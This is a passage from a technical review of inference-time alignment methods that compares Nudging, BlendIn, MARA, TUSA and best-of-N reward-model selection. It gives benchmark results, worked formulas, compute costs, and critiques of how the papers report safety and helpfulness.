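| General knowledge (MMLU) | 17.7% | 57.5% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Science questions | 24.2% | 78.6% | 88.9% | 92.7% |
| Working out dates | 12.5% | 30.4% | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 6.7% | 4.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 7.6% | 33.9% | 42.7% | 11.3% |
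| Average of all 11 tasks | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |

The guided Llama 2 70B model averaged 57.9%, slightly above the directly tuned 70B model's 56.7%. It beat the tuned model or came within about 2 points of it on nine of the 11 tasks, including school mathematics and MMLU. It scored 11 points lower on commonsense questions and 5 points lower on sports questions. OLMo's guided average was also slightly higher than its tuned one, at 40.8% against 39.2%.

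Two puzzles, the coin-flip and last-letter tasks, raise these averages considerably. In the coin-flip task, a coin starts on one side and several people either turn it over or leave it, but the large tuned models tended to answer that the chance was 50%. Without the two tasks, the guided Llama model trails the tuned one by 1.6 points and the guided Gemma model trails by 9.0. Fei and colleagues point out that replacing 5% of Gemma's tokens recovers 93% of the large tuned model's performance, but the 2B guide alone reaches 75%.

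Prompting can also get this effect without a second model. Fei and colleagues gave the untuned models a prompt with three worked examples. This scored 10 to 25 points lower than Nudging on the standard tasks, but slightly higher on open-ended instructions for Llama 2 and Gemma 2. Llama 2's average rating on those instructions was 4.39 out of 5 with the prompt and 4.24 with Nudging.

### Larger guides and better guides

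Fei and colleagues also tested directly whether a small guide can replace a larger one. They kept the upstream model fixed and tried tuned Gemma 2 models of increasing size as guides, on school mathematics, MMLU and science questions. The smallest guide did about as well as the larger ones, although the paper shows this only in a chart.

If larger guides add almost nothing for the 27B upstream model, a larger guide can't close the 11-point gap in mathematics between the guided model and the directly tuned one. Most of that gap must come from the tokens the upstream model writes by itself. A small guide is a good replacement for a large one partly because infrequent intervention limits how much any guide can contribute.

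How good the guide is can still matter a great deal. Three different guides worked with the untuned Gemma 2 27B model.

| Guide | Mathematics, guide alone | Mathematics, guided 27B | MMLU, guide alone | MMLU, guided 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.8% | 74.6% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.5% | 65.3% | 40.9% | 67.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 14.1% | 43.3% | 49.8% | 64.4% |

On MMLU, the guided results differ by less than 3 points. On mathematics they differ by 31 points, and guides that are better at mathematics themselves produce better results. The smallest guide does best there, and the two 7B guides are 22 points apart. The guide's ability therefore matters a lot for mathematics and little for general knowledge, and its parameter count predicts neither result.

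When tuning adds more than style, as it did for Llama 3, combining a large untuned model with a small tuned guide can work less well than using the guide alone. With an 8B guide, the untuned 70B model solved 68.5% of the school mathematics problems, while the guide alone solved 73.3% and the tuned 70B model 82.8%. On MMLU, the combination scored only slightly higher than the guide, at 66.2% against 64.9%. Llama 3's tuning included work on mathematics, code and reasoning, which Fei and colleagues say made the small tuned model better at some tasks than the large untuned one. For mathematics, a developer with these two models would do better to run the 8B model alone. Because tuning now focuses more on such skills, the Llama 3 results are more typical of current models than the Llama 2 results.

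Supplying only a tenth of the words also doesn't cut the guide's computation to a tenth, because the guide has to read the whole text to make its suggestions. Each time it intervenes, it also writes up to 16 tokens ahead to check whether the answer should end there. If it intervenes 40 times in the worked example's 400-token answer, it writes up to 640 tokens. A 7B guide would then add about 22% to the computation of a 70B upstream model, slightly more than a 7B whole-answer aligner would add.

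With both models keeping their caches, adding a 7B guide slowed Llama 2 70B only modestly, to 0.87 times its normal speed. Using an API is more wasteful, because the upstream model writes 16 tokens per request and the system discards everything after the first uncertain one. For Llama 2, the system discarded 73% of the upstream model's tokens. Fei and colleagues report that Nudging was 18.6 times as fast as proxy-tuning, but they ran both without a cache, which puts proxy-tuning at a disadvantage because it makes new requests for every token.

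### When guidance makes things worse

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested this kind of guidance on nine newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using six benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and safety. The guides had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the untuned upstream models had 8 to 9 billion.

Results varied sharply between pairs of guide and upstream model. On its own, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B solved 11% of the school mathematics problems. It solved 59% with a 1B Gemma guide and 58% with a 1B Llama guide, but only 27% with a 1.7B Qwen guide, the largest of the three. Qwen guides also lowered the Qwen upstream model's scores on every benchmark, so using two models from the same family does not guarantee success. Gan and colleagues checked whether the variation arose because some guides' words were too unlike what the upstream model would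 write, but found no significant correlation between such mismatches and performance.

They found that pairs with more guided tokens tended to perform worse, especially when more than about 20% of tokens were guided. The correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Their explanation is that a bad suggestion, such as a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus, leads the upstream model into text where its predictions are less certain, which triggers more interventions and more bad suggestions.

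If the number of interventions were itself the cause, limiting them should help. Gan and colleagues tested this by rejecting all guidance once it exceeded 15% of tokens. The table shows accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems, with their own method, BlendIn, in the last column.

| Guide and upstream model | Guided tokens | Nudging | With 15% cap | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B, Llama 8B | 22% | 27% | 25% | 31% |
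| Qwen 1.7B, Gemma 9B | 23% | 54% | 46% | 56% |
| Gemma 1B, Llama 8B | 15% | 59% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 1B, Gemma 9B | 10% | 67% | 58% | 67% |

The cap made every pair worse, including the two difficult ones with Qwen guides. The last pair lost 9 points even though its average intervention rate was already below the cap, probably because the guide intervenes much more often than average in some answers or parts of answers.

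Gan and colleagues conclude that poor guidance causes frequent intervention. The cap shows that intervening less doesn't help by itself, but it doesn't establish that cause. If a task is hard for the upstream model, the model will be uncertain more often and also make more mistakes, whatever the guide does. The comparison also has only nine pairs per benchmark. A cleaner experiment would take the same unfinished answers, insert words from a good and a bad guide at the same positions, and count how often the upstream model became uncertain afterwards.

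The correlation can be useful either way, because a developer can measure the share of guided tokens on a small sample without an answer key. A share above 20% is a reason to test the pair more carefully.

### Blending the two models' suggestions

BlendIn also consults the guide only when the upstream model's highest probability is below 0.4. It then averages the two distributions instead of accepting the guide's word outright:

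new probability = w × guide's probability + (1 − w) × upstream probability

w = guide's highest probability ÷ (guide's highest + upstream model's highest) + 0.1 × agreement

Agreement is the probability that the upstream model gives to the guide's most probable token. The system caps w at 1 and adds the token with the highest new probability to the answer.

Suppose the upstream model assigns a probability of 0.38 to a minus sign and 0.20 to a plus sign, while the guide assigns 0.35 to the minus and 0.45 to the plus. Nudging would insert the plus. In BlendIn, the guide's weight w is 0.45 ÷ 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.56. The blended probabilities are about 0.36 for the minus and 0.34 for the plus, so the system writes the minus.

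The formula measures how confident the guide is, not whether it is right. If the guide gives its top token a probability above about 0.63, that token is always chosen, because the guide's weight is then so large, and the upstream model's preferences so weak, that no other token can score higher. BlendIn can therefore correct a mistaken guide only when the guide is uncertain.

The measured gains are small. The paper's largest reported improvement, 50%, is a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers out of 100 on XSTest, a safety benchmark. On the full test sets, across three pairs and three benchmarks, six of the nine results didn't change and the other three rose by 1 or 2 points, well within the margin of error.

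Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. With Nudging, the Qwen–Llama pair scores 3% on XSTest in the 100-question sample but 52% on the full set. With BlendIn, the same pair's accuracy in mathematics on the full set is 29% in the main table but 12% in a second table that lists the same data and settings. The evidence that pairs differ greatly is much stronger than the evidence that blending solves the problem.

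### A second model with 4 million parameters

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Token-level Accept or Reject*, shrink the second model to about 4 million parameters. Their method, MARA, adds a three-layer network that only accepts or rejects tokens proposed by the upstream model. The upstream model ranks its likely next tokens by probability, and the network considers them in order until it accepts one. If it rejects all but the last, the system uses the last.

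The probability of choosing a token is the probability of accepting it multiplied by the probability of rejecting each token before it. If the network accepts the first token with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.5, the system chooses the first 70% of the time, the second 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the time, and a later one the remaining 15% of the time. In tests with Llama 3.2 1B, the first token accounted for 66 to 74% of choices and the first three for over 95%.

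The parameter count is a poor measure of the ability behind these decisions, because the network relies on the upstream model to process the text. Its input is that model's last hidden state (4,096 numbers in an 8B Llama model), computed from the question, the answer so far and the candidate token. The network only has to learn which states lead to good answers. MARA is better understood as an 8B model with a tiny addition than as a 4M aligner. Because it needs those hidden states, it also works only for whoever runs the upstream model.

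The training also uses larger models. Zhang and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, with one 7B model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. They then used the same two models to judge the results, so the network was evaluated on the scores it had been trained to improve.

The main measure counts an answer as a win if it is both more helpful and less harmful than the original, a loss if it is worse on both, and a draw otherwise. On this measure, MARA improved instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by 35 to 62% on three safety datasets, but Mistral 7B v0.2 by only 5 to 14%.

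MARA did about as well overall as the 7B Aligner of Ji and colleagues. It was 5.6% and 4.4% ahead on two datasets and 1.8% behind on the third. It did better in all nine comparisons with Mistral upstream models and worse in all six with the 1B and 3B Llama models. MARA's network has only 4 million parameters, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the methods differ and only MARA had trained on the judges' scores.

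The separate harmlessness and helpfulness scores show how MARA improved the combined score. For Mistral v0.3, harmlessness rose by 35 to 65% on the three datasets while helpfulness fell by 2 to 43%. Training on the helpfulness score alone raised helpfulness and lowered harmlessness. The network learned to move answers towards whichever quality its reward favoured, and the combined measure counted many of these trade-offs as draws.

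A transfer test raises doubts about what the network learns. A network trained on Mistral v0.3 improved that model by 7 to 9%, but Llama 3 8B by 18 to 38%. Separately trained models arrange their hidden states differently, so it is unclear how the network could have used Llama's. Some of the gain may come just from choosing less likely tokens. Replacing the network's decisions with random ones at the same rejection rate would test this.

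### Skipping half of the interventions

In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty in the decisions of MARA's network using entropy, which for a choice between two options ranges from 0 (certain) to about 0.693 (an even guess). The entropy was often close to the maximum for both general and safety questions, and throughout the answers.

A network with near-maximum entropy may still have learned slight preferences. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.673, or 97% of the maximum, and many such preferences could add up to a useful effect over an answer. MARA's training also rewards varied choices, so some of the uncertainty may come from the training method.

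Their system, TUSA, lets the network intervene only when it is fairly sure and the word is informative. For each token the upstream model proposes, it calculates a score:

score = (0.693 − entropy) × rarity

Rarity runs from 0 for tokens that appear in almost every document, such as "the", to 1 for the rarest. A 90/10 decision contributes 0.368 to the first factor, while a 60/40 decision contributes only 0.020. If the score falls below a threshold based on the average of the last ten tokens, the system accepts the upstream model's token without having the network check it. This skips about half of the interventions, and those that remain are mostly on nouns and verbs such as "trafficking" or "assist".

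The choice of which tokens to skip matters, since TUSA beat a version that skipped the same share at random by an average of 6 to 12% on the three safety datasets. But confidence wasn't the main source of the benefit. In a test with different threshold settings, TUSA beat MARA by 4.5 to 11%, while a version that used confidence without rarity gained at most 4.5%.

Zhu and colleagues report the same combined measure as MARA, but the separate scores again lead to a different conclusion. The table compares TUSA with MARA on BeaverTails, the largest of the three safety datasets.

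| Upstream model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | +28.3% | −11.6% | +8.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | +28.9% | −19.6% | +4.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +7.1% | −10.1% | −1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.0% | +12.6% | +5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +8.0% | −0.6% | +3.7% |

Across all three datasets, harmlessness fell in eight of the nine comparisons with Mistral models, while the combined score rose in eight of the nine. For Mistral v0.2 on BeaverTails, TUSA's answer was more helpful and less harmful in 159 cases, and worse on both in 126. In about 292 others it was more helpful but more harmful, and in about 122 it was less harmful but less helpful. The combined score counts these 414 cases as draws.

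According to the paper's abstract, TUSA improves "safety preference" by up to 15.6%. That figure is a combined score for Mistral v0.1, and harmlessness fell by 5.5% in the same test. Skipping interventions restored some of the helpfulness that the Mistral models had lost with MARA, but made them somewhat less safe. A developer might want that tradeoff, but it isn't an improvement in safety. With Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness did improve on all three datasets.

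Skipping also saves almost no time. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the number of times the network judged a token by 70%, but the upstream model accounted for 94% of the running time. The network also still has to run at every step to measure its confidence. With a second model this small, the only good reason to intervene less often is to improve the answers. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for each upstream model and dataset, so a developer with a new model would have to repeat the tuning.

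### Choosing among complete answers

The second model intervenes least in best-of-N selection, where a reward model only picks one of N complete answers. The upstream model writes all the text the user reads, so the reward model can't add errors to an answer, but it can pick a wrong answer when a right one is available.

The effect is easy to calculate for two answers. Let p be the upstream model's accuracy, and let q be the probability that the reward model picks the right answer when exactly one of the two is right. If the two answers are independent:

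final accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers the cases where both answers are right. When q is 0.5, the formula gives p, so a reward model that picks at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average. It lowers accuracy only if it tends to pick wrong answers over right ones, for example because they are longer or sound more confident. In the repair-and-damage model, by contrast, a weak aligner can easily lower accuracy.

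Replacing a large reward model with a small one lowers final accuracy by 2p(1 − p) times the difference in q, where p is the upstream model's accuracy and q is how often the reward model picks the correct answer when only one of the two is right. Suppose q is 80% for the large model and 70% for the small one. If the upstream model is 50% accurate, final accuracy falls from 65% to 60%. If it is 95% accurate, the drop is less than 1 point, because it rarely produces one right and one wrong answer. The formula assumes the two answers are independent, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so in practice selection helps less and using a weaker selector lowers accuracy less.

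The formula also assumes that q stays the same, although errors by strong models are harder to spot. The closest available test of size in this role is Zhou and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o as filters. The small filter came closest to the large one where neither helped much, so the result supports replacement only where filtering adds little. The two filters also came from different families, so the test compares overall ability more than size. A proper test would use reward models of several sizes from one family, trained on the same preferences, to choose from the same stored answers. It would take little compute, because the upstream model would write the answers only once.

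In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare best-of-N with using reward models to guide each token. One model scores helpfulness (r), another scores harm (c), and the system picks the answer with the highest value of r − λc. A higher λ gives harm more weight. Suppose answer A has r = 3 and c = 2, while answer B has r = 2.2 and c = −1. With λ = 0, the system picks A. With λ = 0.6, the value they calculated for Llama 3.2 3B, A scores 1.8 and B scores 2.8, so the system picks B.

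The upstream model first answers a small set of questions several times, and a search then finds the value of λ at which the average harm just meets a chosen limit. A lower value exceeds the limit, and a higher one reduces helpfulness unnecessarily. Changing the safety requirement therefore requires recalculating only λ, not retraining the upstream model.

On 1,024 questions from BeaverTails, best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that left the upstream model unchanged. When reward models judged the results, every token-level method made Llama 3.2 3B less harmful but also less helpful than it was without guidance. Chittepu and colleagues explain that a reward model trained on complete answers is poor at scoring unfinished ones. A token-level method that trained its scorer to predict the finished answer's score did better than the other token-level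 methods. An ordinary reward model appears to be better at choosing among finished answers than at guiding individual tokens.

The benefit of the calculated λ depends on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, best-of-N scored almost the same at every value of λ. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models), so Chittepu and colleagues argue that it was judging general quality. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that the improvement appears mainly when the judges are similar to the models that selected the answers. The study's main tests don't vary the size of those selecting models.

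Best-of-N takes a lot of computation even with a tiny reward model. In the worked example, writing four answers instead of one adds 168 trillion operations, or 240%. An 8B reward model that reads the question and all four answers adds another 39%, and a 1B model adds 5%. Replacing a 70B reward model with the 1B one would cut total computation by about half, but the system would still need almost three and a half times as much as the upstream model alone. The upstream model can write the four answers in parallel, so the delay may grow much less than the computation. The user still sees nothing until the slowest answer is complete and the reward model has scored all four.
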